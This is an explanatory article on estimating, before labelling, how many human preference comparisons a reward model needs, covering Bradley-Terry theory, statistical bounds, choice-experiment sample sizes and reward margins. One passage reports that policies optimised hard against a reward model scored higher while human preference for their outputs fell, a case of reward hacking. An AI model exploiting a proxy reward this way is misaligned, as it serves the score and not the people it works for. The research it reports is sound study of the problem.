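# Forecasting how much preference data a reward model needs before the data are collected

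## What is being forecast, and what is known before labelling starts?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, a single number that should be higher for responses people like better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers adjust a large language model, called the policy, so that its responses earn higher scores. The reward model learns from comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, two responses, and an annotator's choice between them. Annotators cost money and agencies schedule them weeks ahead, so whoever orders comparisons usually has to decide how many to order before seeing how well a reward model trained on them performs.

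### From a choice between two summaries to a score

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, hired labelers to choose between short summaries of Reddit posts. One example post comes from a 20-year-old who wants tips for a first date at the beach, and who once had a girlfriend for three years without ever going on a date. One summary calls it a first date after three years in a relationship and describes the writer as terrified. Another calls it a first ever date, mentions cycling and nerves, and leaves out the girlfriend. Sensible people could prefer either, and the dataset records which summary the labeler picked but not why.

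To turn such choices into scores, Stiennon and colleagues started from a language model that could already write summaries, attached a linear layer with a single output, and trained the result to predict which summary the labeler had picked. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the true scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

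P(annotator prefers A) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The difference r(A) − r(B) is the reward margin. A is chosen 50% of the time at a margin of 0, 73% at a margin of 1, and 95% at a margin of 3. Elo ratings in chess work the same way. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) makes this comparison in describing its method for learning rewards from pairs of short video clips.

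Training replaces the unknown r with a learned score s. For a comparison in which the annotator chose A over B, the loss is

loss = −log σ(s(A) − s(B)),

and training minimises its average over all comparisons. A learned margin of 0 costs 0.69, a margin of 1 in the right direction costs 0.31, and a margin of 1 in the wrong direction costs 1.31. Each training step therefore raises the chosen response relative to the rejected one, most strongly where the learned order contradicts the annotator.

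The formula uses only the difference between two responses' scores, so comparisons can determine margins but never absolute scores. Adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt changes none of the probabilities. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) notes that it does not change the best policy either, under the usual penalty for straying from the original model. The formula also predicts some disagreement. At a margin of 1, 27 labels in 100 favor the worse response even if every annotator behaves exactly as the formula assumes. The share of such labels in a dataset is its flip rate.

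### What the requirement depends on

The sample requirement is the smallest number of comparisons at which a reward model reaches a stated target with high probability. (Some allowance for chance is necessary, because two batches of the same size produce different models.) It is a function of four things:

n = n(target, starting model, source of pairs, label noise)

The starting model matters because the comparisons only have to supply information about good responses that it doesn't already have. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four public preference datasets, and the 7-billion-parameter models gained less from each doubling of the data than the smaller ones. The training method also affects how much data is needed. The method in *ResponseRank* (2025), which also uses signals of how strong each preference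 is, matched the final benchmark score of ordinary Bradley-Terry training with about 30% fewer pairs.

The source of the pairs can have a large effect. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) generated N responses to each prompt and paired the best with a random one of the others. With N = 16, 2,048 pairs gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2. This is a fourfold saving in pairs, but not necessarily in labelling effort, because another reward model chose the best responses. A human who found the best of sixteen by knock-out would make fifteen pairwise choices (Pukdee and colleagues say four, which is the number of rounds), or about 31,000 for the whole set, compared with 8,192 for N = 2. This count doesn't apply to an annotator who can spot the best of sixteen at a glance, as with images.

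Label noise comes from near-ties, carelessness, and annotators who want different things. More data can average out random errors, but it can't correct labels that are consistently biased. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) trained language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters directly on preferences about helpfulness. Models trained on HelpSteer3, where annotators compared assistant responses under explicit guidelines, improved steadily as the budget grew. Models trained on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which infers preferences from Reddit votes, fell below the untrained baseline in all three model families. Noisy votes are probably not the only reason, since the responses in that dataset are forum comments, which are very different from an assistant's. For some combinations of data source and target, there may be no amount of data that is enough.

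### Four targets that come apart

"Good enough" can mean at least four things for a reward model.

- Pairwise accuracy is the share of held-out pairs that the reward model orders correctly, meaning that s(A) − s(B) has the same sign as r(A) − r(B).
- Margin error is the average squared difference between the learned margin and the true one.
- Regret is the true score of the best available response minus the true score of the response that the reward model ranks first, averaged over prompts.
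- Policy gain is the improvement in the policy after training against the reward model. Researchers report it as an increase in true reward or as a win rate, the share of head-to-head contests that the policy's responses win against a reference.

Outside experiments, nobody knows r, so accuracy means agreement with the annotators' choices. Because some of those choices are flips, even a perfect reward model scores below 100%. Experimenters often avoid this problem by replacing the annotators with a large existing reward model, called a gold reward model, and treating its scores as the truth. Pukdee and colleagues used one from the Skywork series.

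To see how far the targets can diverge, suppose three reward models score five responses, A to E, to one prompt.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Pairwise accuracy | Margin error | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 4 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | | | |
| Model 1 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 90% | 1.69 | 2.5 |
| Model 2 | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 | 100% | 3.93 | 0 |
| Model 3 | 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 40% | 2.50 | 0 |

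Model 1 orders nine of the ten pairs correctly and has the smallest margin error, but it is the only model that fails to pick the best response, and it loses 2.5 of a possible 4 points. Model 2 orders every pair correctly, but its margins are a tenth of the correct size, so it estimates a 56% chance that an annotator prefers A to B when the true chance is 92%. Model 3 orders fewer than half of the pairs correctly and still picks the best response.

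Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, derives the worst-case regret for any evaluator that chooses among K candidates. With pairwise accuracy a, regret can reach (1 − a) × K(K − 1)/2, as a fraction of the full range of outcomes and capped at 1. With five candidates, 90% accuracy therefore gives no guarantee on regret, and guaranteeing a loss of at most 5% of the range requires 99.5% accuracy. A typical reward model will do much better than the worst case, but the guarantee weakens as the number of candidates grows, and RLHF chooses among an enormous number of possible responses. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that no bound on regret in terms of pairwise error can hold uniformly across all problems, and that pairwise error and squared error are generally incomparable.

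Policy gain also depends on the optimiser. Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies against the same reward model, optimising some more strongly than others. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but with heavier optimisation labelers' preference for them fell further and further below what the reward model predicted, until its scores were negatively correlated with human preference. The reward model's accuracy on any fixed set of pairs was the same throughout. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) adds that accuracy on benchmark pairs can also mislead because during RLHF the reward model scores only the current policy's outputs, which may be quite unlike the benchmark's.

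The target people want to forecast is usually different from the one they can easily measure. In *Lecture 8* of the course accompanying his RLHF textbook, Nathan Lambert calls benchmark accuracy "a proxy for a proxy". Even an excellent forecast of how many comparisons a reward model needs to reach 75% accuracy may not predict how many are needed to get a better policy.

### What the planner has to go on

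Three quantities could plausibly inform a forecast: reward margins, annotator agreement (the share of pairs on which two independent annotators make the same choice), and feature coverage (how well the pairs span the differences between responses that matter where the model will be used). Which of these a planner can compute depends on what they already have.

| In hand | Reward margins | Annotator agreement | Feature coverage |
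|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and responses, no labels | No, only guesses from an existing model | No | Yes, if the pairs are fixed |
| A labelled pilot | Rough estimates | Yes, if pairs have two or more labels | Yes |
| Earlier datasets | Yes, for those datasets | Yes, where someone measured it | Yes, including overlap with the new prompts |

Coverage is the only quantity that needs no annotators. The usual method is to turn each response into a vector of features and measure how the differences between paired responses are spread. Pukdee and colleagues use the connectivity degree, which is the smallest ratio of the disagreement between two reward functions on the training comparisons to their disagreement on the test distribution, and doesn't depend on annotators' choices. A value near zero means that two reward functions could agree on almost everything in the training set and still differ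 on the test distribution. Shen and colleagues used a simpler measure, the similarity between the two responses in each pair, and found many more near-duplicates in Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset than in UltraFeedback, a dataset with machine-generated labels. But if annotators pick the best of N responses and the pair depends on their pick, the planner doesn't know the pairs until the labels arrive.

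Margins and agreement both have to be measured with people. A language model acting as judge can label the same pair many times at little cost, but its consistency with itself doesn't measure how often people agree. Banerjee and colleagues had a judge vote 32 times on every pair, and on average 91.9% of its votes matched its own majority for helpfulness and 88.1% for summaries. Two human annotators, working on a separate sample of 50 comparisons per task, agreed with each other on 80% of the helpfulness comparisons and 60% of the summary comparisons. Because the samples differ, the judge's figures and the annotators' aren't strictly comparable.

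A pilot, meaning a small first batch of labelled comparisons, can be designed to estimate annotator agreement and margins. Measuring agreement requires at least two annotators to label the same pair, and the estimate is still imprecise with a small sample. With 50 doubly labelled pairs and agreement around 80%, the standard error is nearly 6 percentage points. Estimating a margin directly takes more labels per pair. If eight of ten annotators choose A, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a margin of log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. Fitting a first reward model to the pilot and calculating margins from its scores takes fewer labels, but it means relying on a model trained on very little data. A pilot also gives the first points of a learning curve (performance plotted against the number of comparisons), though early batches may be unrepresentative. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, describes a typical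 contract as weekly deliveries over six weeks, with the first weeks used for calibration and a larger share of the early data discarded.

Earlier datasets offer the most information, including complete learning curves, but for another project's combination of model, pairs and annotators. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, turn this information into a budgeting recipe. The planner picks a target benchmark score, reads the necessary amount of data off the Skywork curve, and multiplies by the cost per label. For an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best previous open reward model, the recipe gives 1.8% of a 16-million-pair mixture, or about 290,000 curated pairs. The recommended split in their worked example exceeds its $50,000 budget, because 50,000 human labels at $0.50 and 500,000 machine labels at $0.05 already use all of it, and the plan also includes several million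 more pairs. That error is easy to fix, but the recipe also assumes that the curve carries over to another project. This is a harder problem because Shen and colleagues found that the gain from doubling the data varied with both the dataset and the base model.

### Dataset sizes and labelling costs

Past projects offer little guidance on how much preference data to collect. For a system that answers questions by browsing the web, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, trained reward models on about 16,000 comparisons and kept another 5,500 for evaluation, so an order for labels has to cover test data too. Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 comparisons. Shen and colleagues see no consensus on how large a preference dataset should be, and cite Llama 2, whose reward model was still improving at 2.9 million comparisons. Liu and colleagues trained their Skywork reward models on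 26 million pairs from a pool of 40 million. The largest of these training sets is about 1,600 times the size of the smallest, but machines did most of its curation, and fewer than 500,000 of the Skywork pairs went through full human verification.

Banerjee and colleagues estimated in November 2026 that a human comparison costs $1.30 to $1.55. They divided the crowdworker bill for an earlier data collection, at least $60,000, by its 39,000 to 45,000 samples, so the figure covers only labour. Their synthetic comparisons, in which language models write the responses and choose between them, cost about 1 cent each for helpfulness and 2 cents for summaries. Liu and colleagues report $0.10 to $0.70 per annotated pair, which is probably low because some of the authors labelled for free.

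At $1.30 per comparison, the WebGPT training set would cost about $21,000, the summarisation set about $84,000, and a set of 2.9 million nearly $3.8 million. Human labels for all 26 million Skywork pairs would cost around $34 million, compared with roughly $265,000 at the synthetic price for helpfulness. Lambert treats a contract of about $500,000 as small. At $1.30 each, that buys some 385,000 comparisons, and if the target needs only half of them, $250,000 is wasted. If the order is too small, a late top-up may mean waiting for annotators, because vendors plan their workforce weeks or months ahead. It may also mean generating new responses, because fresh comparisons should come from the current family of models.

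## What number does statistical theory give when the features are known?

Statistical theory can convert a target into a number of comparisons if the true reward is a weighted sum of features that the planner can already measure. A feature might be a response's length, or whether it cites a source. In a language model the features are usually the outputs of the layer just before the score, and even a small model has about two thousand of them. If φ(A) is the vector of d features of response A and θ is the vector of d weights, then

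r(A) = θ·φ(A) = θ₁φ₁(A) + … + θ_dφ_d(A).

The planner knows φ, and the comparisons have to reveal θ.

### The information in one comparison

Let z = φ(A) − φ(B) be the difference between the two responses' features. The reward margin is θ·z, so under the Bradley-Terry model the annotator chooses A with probability p = σ(θ·z). Let y be 1 if the annotator chooses A and 0 otherwise. The log-likelihood of the label is

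y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p),

and its slope with respect to θ is (y − p)z. A label therefore pushes the estimate along z, and pushes harder the more it differs from what θ predicts. The Fisher information, which measures how sharply data single out the true weights, is the average of this slope times its own transpose. Since y has variance p(1 − p),

I = E[(y − p)²] zzᵀ = p(1 − p) zzᵀ,

where zzᵀ, the outer product, is a d × d matrix with zᵢzⱼ in row i and column j.

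If both responses are equally long, the length entry of z is zero, and the label carries no information about the weight on length. The factor p(1 − p) is largest, at 0.25, when both responses are equally likely to be chosen. It falls to 0.197 at a margin of 1 and 0.045 at a margin of 3, because we learn little from a choice that was almost certain beforehand.

The total information is the sum of the information from each independent comparison. With many comparisons, the covariance matrix of the estimated weights is approximately the inverse of this total, provided the estimate minimises the training loss given earlier. If a single feature differs by one unit in every pair and every pair is a near-tie, n comparisons carry n/4 units of information, so the variance of the estimated weight is about 4/n. With 400 comparisons, the standard error is about 0.1.

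For d features, let Σ be the average of zzᵀ over the n comparisons. The margin error on those pairs is (θ̂ − θ)ᵀΣ(θ̂ − θ), where θ̂ is the estimate. If p is the same for every pair, the total information is n p(1 − p)Σ and the covariance of θ̂ is Σ⁻¹ / (n p(1 − p)). The expected margin error is then

trace(ΣΣ⁻¹) / (n p(1 − p)) = d / (n p(1 − p)),

since ΣΣ⁻¹ is the identity matrix and its diagonal sums to d. Each feature adds the same amount of error, however the features are scaled or correlated. The typical error in a margin is the square root of this expression, so it falls as √(d/n). Halving it takes four times as many comparisons, and doubling the number of features doubles the requirement.

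Suppose a reward model has 2,048 features and the target is a mean squared margin error of 0.25, so that learned margins are typically off by half a point. For a true margin of 1, the model would then estimate a 62% or 82% chance that the annotator prefers A, when the true chance is 73%. If every pair is a near-tie, the formula gives 2,048 / (0.25 × 0.25), or about 33,000 comparisons, which would cost roughly $43,000 at $1.30 each. This forecast requires no labels, but it assumes far more comparisons than features and covers error on pairs like those in the training set.

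### A guarantee for finite samples

The calculation above is an approximation for large samples. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved a bound that holds for any n. With probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_(Σ+λI) ≤ C √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB² ).

The symbols have these meanings:

- θ* is the vector of true weights, and θ̂ is the estimate that minimises the training loss.
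- ‖v‖_M stands for √(vᵀMv). When λ = 0, the left-hand side is the square root of the margin error on the training pairs.
- I is here the identity matrix, and λ is a small positive number that keeps the bound valid when the comparisons leave some direction in feature space untested. If they leave none untested, λ can be 0.
- B is the greatest length that θ* can have, and L (used in γ below) is the greatest length of any feature vector.
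- δ is the chance of failure that the planner accepts.
- C is a fixed constant, for which Zhu and colleagues give no value.
- γ = 1 / (2 + e^(−LB) + e^(LB)) is the curvature constant.

The curvature constant γ equals p(1 − p) at a margin of LB. This is the curvature of the loss at its flattest point, and the proof treats every comparison as if it were that uninformative. For large LB, γ is close to e^(−LB), so it shrinks exponentially as the range of rewards grows. The exponent seems to contain an error, because two rewards that each lie between −LB and LB can differ by 2LB. The same paper's theorem for rankings split into pairs, which includes single pairs as a special case, uses 2LB.

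To avoid this problem, the table below uses the largest possible margin directly. It gives the number of comparisons needed for 2,048 features, a margin error of 0.25 and a 5% chance of failure. The third column applies the large-sample formula as if every pair had the largest margin, and the last column sets the unknown C to 1.

| Largest margin | p(1 − p) at that margin | Large-sample formula | Bound with C = 1 |
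|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.197 | 42,000 | 212,000 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 181,000 | 4.0 million |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 1.2 million | 186 million |

The two columns diverge because the large-sample formula divides by γ and the bound divides by γ². In a dataset where most margins are below 1 and a few reach 5, the number of labels needed is probably much nearer the top of the third column than the bottom of the fourth. A planner who took the bound literally would order thousands of times too many labels. The bound's dependence on d and n is more useful, and it agrees with the large-sample calculation.

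Annotators sometimes rank several responses to a prompt instead of comparing two. In the bound for this case, n is the number of rankings. To train InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, OpenAI split each ranking into all its pairs, so a ranking of four responses supplied six pairs. The additional pairs affect the bound only through Σ. Zhu and colleagues also show that, when the sample is large, fitting the probability of the whole ranking gives a lower variance than splitting it into pairs.

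Regret can stay high however many comparisons the planner collects. Zhu and colleagues constructed a problem with four responses in which choosing the one with the highest estimated score has an expected regret of at least 0.1 for every n above 1. They instead score each policy by the lowest value consistent with the data, which penalises responses that rarely appear in the comparisons. Regret then falls as √(d/n), multiplied by a factor that depends on how well the comparisons cover the features of the best responses.

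### Whether a better algorithm could avoid the dependence on d

The number of comparisons needed grows with the number of unknown weights, whichever estimator is used. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) proved this in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* for d items that each have their own score, like players in a chess league. This is a special case of the weighted sum, with one feature per item that is 1 for that item and 0 for all others. They showed that the minimax squared error (the worst-case squared error of the best possible estimator), averaged over the pairs compared, is proportional to d/n, where n is the number of comparisons. Ordinary maximum likelihood achieves this up to a constant factor.

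If the planner wants the scores themselves, the sum of squared errors over all d items is at best proportional to d²/n, and only if the compared pairs connect the items well. The extra factor of d arises because each comparison involves only two items. An average item appears in 2n/d of the n comparisons, so its squared error is proportional to d/n, and adding the errors of all d items gives d²/n.

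Shah and colleagues also ran simulations, which supply the constant that the theory leaves open. With scores between −1 and 1 and normally distributed noise, the total squared error for d items and n comparisons was at most about 9d²/n on well-connected sets of pairs. At that rate, scoring 100 items with a typical error of 0.2 per score takes up to about 22,500 comparisons.

The result requires a limit on the range of scores. Without one, the minimax error is infinite, because large margins all make the choice nearly certain and are hard to tell apart. An annotator contradicts the true order about 9 times in 10,000 at a margin of 7 and about once in 10,000 at a margin of 9, so a few hundred labels would usually be unanimous at either margin.

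Scoring each response separately would be useless for a reward model. Each new comparison usually brings two new responses, so d would be twice n and d/n would never fall. Shared features let a judgement about one response inform the score of another, and the forecast then depends on the number of features.

### When only a few features matter

Less data can be enough if most of the weights are zero. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, analysed rewards that depend on an unknown set of only k of the d features. They proved that the minimax margin error is then proportional to k log(d/k)/n instead of d/n. The factor k comes from estimating the k nonzero weights, and the logarithm is there because those weights must also be found.

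The estimator that achieves this rate has to try every set of k features, which is infeasible for a language model. A practical alternative is to add to the training loss a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. The penalty drives most weights to exactly zero, and under an extra condition on the features, this method comes close to the same rate.

Yao and colleagues tested the penalty on Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model with 2,048 features in its last layer before the score. When they froze the rest of the model and trained only the last layer, the penalty raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by at least 3%. On a dataset of judgements about helpful and harmless responses, the trained layer used about 4.5% of the features with 800 comparisons and 7.5% with 3,200. If k is 92 or 154, the numbers of features those percentages represent, k log(d/k) is about 290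 or 400. That would reduce the data requirement by a factor of five to seven compared with using all 2,048 features. But the number of features in use was still rising with the amount of data, so neither 92 nor 154 is a reliable estimate of k, and a planner wouldn't have either number before labelling.

Their bound for the infeasible estimator has an explicit constant, so it can be used to calculate a sample size. With margins of at most 1, k = 92 and the same target as before, it gives about 1.5 million comparisons, while the large-sample formula for all 2,048 features gives 42,000. Sparsity can only make the problem easier, so the larger number must come from slack in the proof. A planner can use a theorem's better rate to see how the requirement scales, but comparing the numbers from two theorems can make the easier problem appear to need more data.

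### How choice experiments set their sample sizes

Researchers in health economics, transport and marketing have a similar problem, and some calculate sample sizes beforehand. In a discrete choice experiment, respondents choose between alternatives described by a few attributes, and the researcher estimates the weight of each attribute. In one study, patients chose between osteoporosis drugs that differed in route of administration, effectiveness, nausea, duration of treatment and cost. The standard model is the multinomial logit, which reduces to the Bradley-Terry model when there are two alternatives.

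The best-known rule of thumb, by Johnson and Orme, is

N > 500c / (t·a),

where N is the number of respondents, c is the largest number of levels that any attribute has, t is the number of choices each respondent makes, and a is the number of alternatives per choice. *Preferences for postpartum pelvic floor muscle rehabilitation among pregnant women* used c = 4, t = 10 and a = 3. This gives 2,000/30, so 67 respondents, who would make 670 choices between them.

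Respondents see N·t·a alternatives in total. Dividing by c gives the number of times each level of the attribute with the most levels appears, if the levels appear equally often. The rule therefore requires at least 500 appearances per level. It has no accuracy target and does not depend on noise or the number of attributes. For pairwise comparisons with two-level features and one comparison per annotator, it gives about 500 comparisons whether there are two features or 2,048. With 2,048 features, there would be about four unknown weights for every label.

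Assele, Meulders and Vandebroek (2023), in *Sample size selection for discrete choice experiments using design features*, checked rules for choosing a sample size against exact calculations for about 5,200 simulated surveys. They propose 150 choices per coefficient, so the sample size grows with the number of features. For 2,048 features, it would be about 307,000 comparisons, which is far outside the range of surveys for which they chose the constant. They also tried to predict the ratio of standard error to coefficient, which determines the required sample size, from the numbers of choices, alternatives, attribute levels and coefficients. These explained only 9% of the ratio's variation. Much of the rest must come from the sizes of the coefficients, which a planner can't know in advance.

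### A formula based on the Fisher information

Rose and Bliemer (2013), in *Sample size requirements for stated choice experiments*, addressed this problem with a parametric method. The researcher writes down the full list of choices that respondents will face and guesses the coefficients. The guesses give the choice probabilities, and these give the Fisher information from one respondent who answers the whole list. Inverting that matrix gives a one-respondent variance v for each coefficient. Talebi (2024), in *Simulation in discrete choice models evaluation*, sets out the remaining steps. With N respondents the standard error is √(v/N), and the coefficient β is statistically significant if it is at least z standard errors from zero (here z is a number, usually 1.96, and no longer a feature difference). Solving for N gives

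N = z²v / β².

If v = 4 and β = 0.3, then N = 3.84 × 4 / 0.09, or about 171 respondents. A study that tests several coefficients needs the largest N calculated for any of them.

Even with perfect guesses, 171 respondents will produce a statistically significant result only about half the time, because the estimate will otherwise fall below 0.3, the threshold for significance at this sample size. de Bekker-Grob, Donkers and colleagues (2015), in *Sample Size Requirements for Discrete-Choice Experiments in Healthcare*, allow for this by adding a second term to z. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the term is 0.84, which raises the requirement in the example to 349.

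For the osteoporosis survey, the method shows that three respondents would be enough to detect the effect of nausea at a 5% significance level and 80% power, but 190 would be needed to detect a preference between a monthly tablet and an injection every four months. The actual survey had 117 respondents. The method is simple but uncommon. Of 69 health-related choice experiments published in 2012, four used any parametric calculation, and the reports of 49 didn't clearly explain how the sample size was chosen.

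De Bekker-Grob and colleagues compared the standard errors that the method predicts for 117 respondents with those from the survey, and described them as quite similar. Most were, but the actual standard error for the preference for any drug over none was 0.218, twice the predicted 0.109. A sample-size forecast based on the predicted value would be too small by a factor of four. A likely reason for the gap is that the calculation treats sixteen answers from one patient as independent, although a patient who dislikes medication will tend to refuse it every time. The check was also lenient, because the coefficient guesses came from the survey itself.

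### What happens when the guesses are wrong

The formula squares the coefficient, so errors in the guess have a large effect. If the true coefficient in the example is 0.15 instead of 0.3, and v stays the same, the study needs 683 respondents instead of 171. Assele and colleagues found a similar problem with methods that don't use guesses. When the smallest coefficient was below 0.2, every method they tested often gave samples that were much too small. For about a fifth of those surveys, even the best method gave a third of the required sample or less.

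De Bekker-Grob and colleagues suggest getting the guesses from a pilot with 20 to 40 respondents. In the example, a pilot of 30 has a standard error of √(4/30), or 0.37, which is larger than the coefficient. An estimate one standard error too high would be 0.67, for which the formula gives 35 respondents, while an estimate one standard error too low would be −0.07, for which it gives about 3,600. A pilot large enough to estimate the coefficient well would be a substantial part of the main study.

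*Delivery preferences for psychological intervention in cardiac rehabilitation* used a pilot to calculate how many patients a full study would need to estimate each coefficient. The required sample ranged from 2 patients for cost to 126,596 for receiving a printed leaflet. Designing the survey for a range of possible coefficients, instead of a single guess for each, reduced the leaflet figure only to 120,853. That figure may be so large because patients are indifferent to leaflets, or because the pilot's estimate was close to zero by chance. *Preferences in adolescents and young people's sexual and reproductive health services* also used a pilot to calculate sample sizes, for a survey in Nigeria. The largest was impractical, so the researchers settled for 859.

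Guesses also affect which choices the researcher puts in the survey. Efficient designs avoid questions with an obvious answer, since p(1 − p) is then close to zero, but the researcher has to guess the coefficients to know which answers are obvious. Talebi cites earlier work in which wrong guesses led to a worse design than assuming every coefficient was zero.

### What a neural reward model lacks

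The parametric method needs known features, a list of the choices people will be asked to make, and guesses of the coefficients. A planner who freezes a language model and trains only the last layer knows the features. Once the responses exist, the planner can also list the pairs and use the frozen model to compute every feature difference before any annotator sees them. The planner has less control over those differences than a health economist, who can raise a drug's price and leave everything else the same. A longer response usually differs in hundreds of other features too.

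Choice experiments test whether individual coefficients differ from zero, but few people care whether a particular weight in a reward model does. Margin error is a more suitable target. The large-sample formula for it requires only a rough value of p(1 − p), rather than guesses of 2,048 separate weights, which would be hopeless. If all margins are below 2, p(1 − p) lies between 0.105 and 0.25, so a wrong guess within that range changes the forecast by a factor of at most 2.4.

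Most developers, however, train the whole network, so the features change as the labels arrive. Zhu and colleagues assume fixed features for simplicity, and note that InstructGPT's were trainable. Without fixed features, d has no clear value. Setting it to the 2,048 outputs of Llama-3.2-1B gives the earlier figure of 33,000 comparisons for near-ties, while setting it to the model's roughly one billion trainable weights gives 16 billion. The second figure is far too high, given that the WebGPT reward models learned from about 16,000 comparisons. The effective number of features must be far smaller than the number of weights, but the theory for fixed features doesn't provide a way to calculate it. Findings about frozen features also may not apply when the whole network is trained. When Yao and colleagues trained it, their sparsity penalty improved accuracy by only 0.9%, and that was at the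 best penalty strength on a curve fitted to the test results.

Freezing the features makes the calculation possible again, but it can also make the target unreachable. The formula assumes that some weighted sum of the features equals the true reward. If no weighted sum of the frozen features can separate a correct proof from a plausible wrong one, the margin error will level off as comparisons are added, and any number of comparisons the formula gives will be too low.

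## Do reward margins show how much data is needed?

Wide reward margins can either reduce or increase the amount of data needed. If one response is much better than another, even a crude estimate of their scores will put them in the right order. But annotators then nearly always choose the same response and, as the previous section showed, such predictable labels carry little information about the size of the difference. Whether wide margins save data therefore depends partly on whether the planner needs the order of the responses or the size of the differences.

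### Votes on a single pair

Suppose n independent annotators vote on one pair with margin m. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each picks the better response with probability p = σ(m), so its share of the votes has an expected value of p and a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). To settle the order at the usual 95% confidence level, p has to be 1.96 standard errors above one half, which gives

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / (p − ½)².

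Estimating the margin m with a standard error of 0.5 takes 4 / (p(1 − p)) votes, because each vote provides p(1 − p) units of Fisher information about m.

| Margin | Chance that a vote is right | Votes to settle the order | Votes to measure the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 380 | 16 |
| 1 | 73% | 14 | 20 |
| 3 | 95% | 1 | 89 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 1 | 600 |

For narrow margins, determining the order of two responses takes about 15/m² votes, so halving the margin quadruples the number of votes needed. Kong and Yang (2023), in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, proved a bound of the same form for a whole reward function. If every label is right with probability at least ½ + Δ, the number of labels their method needs grows as 1/Δ². Their labelers judge single actions as good or bad instead of comparing two responses, and the basic version of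 the method needs Δ as an input. In their simulations with a fixed number of labels, the average error of the resulting policy fell from 0.05 to 0.005 as Δ rose from 0.02 to 0.1.

The last column of the table shows the opposite pattern. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) gives the example of an online shop whose customers skip nearly everything it recommends. From the skips alone, the shop can't distinguish a product they mildly dislike from one they would never consider.

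### How much error a wide margin tolerates

A reward model usually gets only one label per pair, so it has to estimate each margin from labels on other pairs. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) starts from the fact that the learned order is right whenever the error in the learned margin is smaller than the true margin. If the true margin is 3, a learned margin of 0.5 still has the correct sign despite an error of 2.5, whereas an error of only 0.3 can reverse the order if the true margin is 0.2.

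This leads to a bound on pairwise accuracy. For any threshold k,

accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs with a margin of at least k) − (margin error) / k²,

because at most (margin error)/k² of the pairs can have an error of k or more. Suppose 90% of test pairs have margins of at least 1 and the margin error is 0.25. Accuracy is then at least 65%. If every margin were twice as wide and the margin error stayed the same, the guarantee would rise to 84%.

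The margin error wouldn't stay the same, though, because labels on wider pairs carry less information. The large-sample formula from the previous section can combine the two effects. Suppose that all pairs have margin m and the planner wants a typical error of half the margin. The requirement is then

n = d / (0.25 × m² × p(1 − p)).

With 2,048 features, the formula gives 830,000 comparisons at a margin of 0.2 and 42,000 at a margin of 1. The minimum is about 19,000, at a margin of 2.4, where annotators pick the better response 92% of the time. At a margin of 5, the formula gives 49,000, but it is only a rough guide for wide margins. Just 330 of those 49,000 labels would favor the worse response, far fewer than the number of weights to estimate. Still, widening very narrow margins should greatly reduce the number of comparisons needed, with little or no reduction once margins are already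 fairly wide.

Pukdee and colleagues tested the benefit of wider margins with 16 synthetic items, each scored between −1 and 1 by a small neural network. For each prompt, they made a second set of scores by ranking the items and spacing them evenly, 0.125 apart. This kept their order but widened the narrowest margins. They then trained one reward model on comparisons generated from each set of scores. The evenly spaced scores gave much higher accuracy when there were few comparisons, but this advantage shrank as the number of comparisons grew. It was largest on the 10% of pairs with the narrowest original margins.

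The experiment supports the argument about order, but it could hardly have shown that wide margins make labels less informative. Scores between −1 and 1 limit margins to at most 2, so every label was still quite informative. A planner also can't change how strongly people prefer one response to another. They can only choose different pairs, which changes both the margins and what the reward model learns about.

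### When the best response rarely has a close rival

For regret, the important margins are those between the best response to a prompt and its rivals. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, describe them with a margin condition. For any rival and any t between 0 and ½, the share of prompts on which the best response beats that rival with a probability of at most ½ + t must be no more than

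c × t^(α/(1−α)),

where c is a constant and α lies between 0 and 1. A larger α means fewer near-ties. With c = 1 and α = 0.5, the best response can have a win probability below 60% on at most 10% of prompts. With α = 0.75, the limit is 0.1%. At α = 0 the condition rules nothing out.

Let E be the squared error of the learned scores, summed over responses and averaged over prompts. Luo and colleagues prove that under this condition regret is at most a constant times E^(1/(3−2α)). They also prove that, for deep networks, E falls as the number of comparisons N grows, at best roughly in proportion to 1/√N. Together these results show how much more data is needed to halve the bound on regret.

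| α | Luo and colleagues' exponent | Data needed to halve the bound | With the tighter exponent 1/(2−α) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 64 times | 16 times |
| 0.5 | 1/2 | 16 times | 8 times |
| Close to 1 | 1 | 4 times | 4 times |

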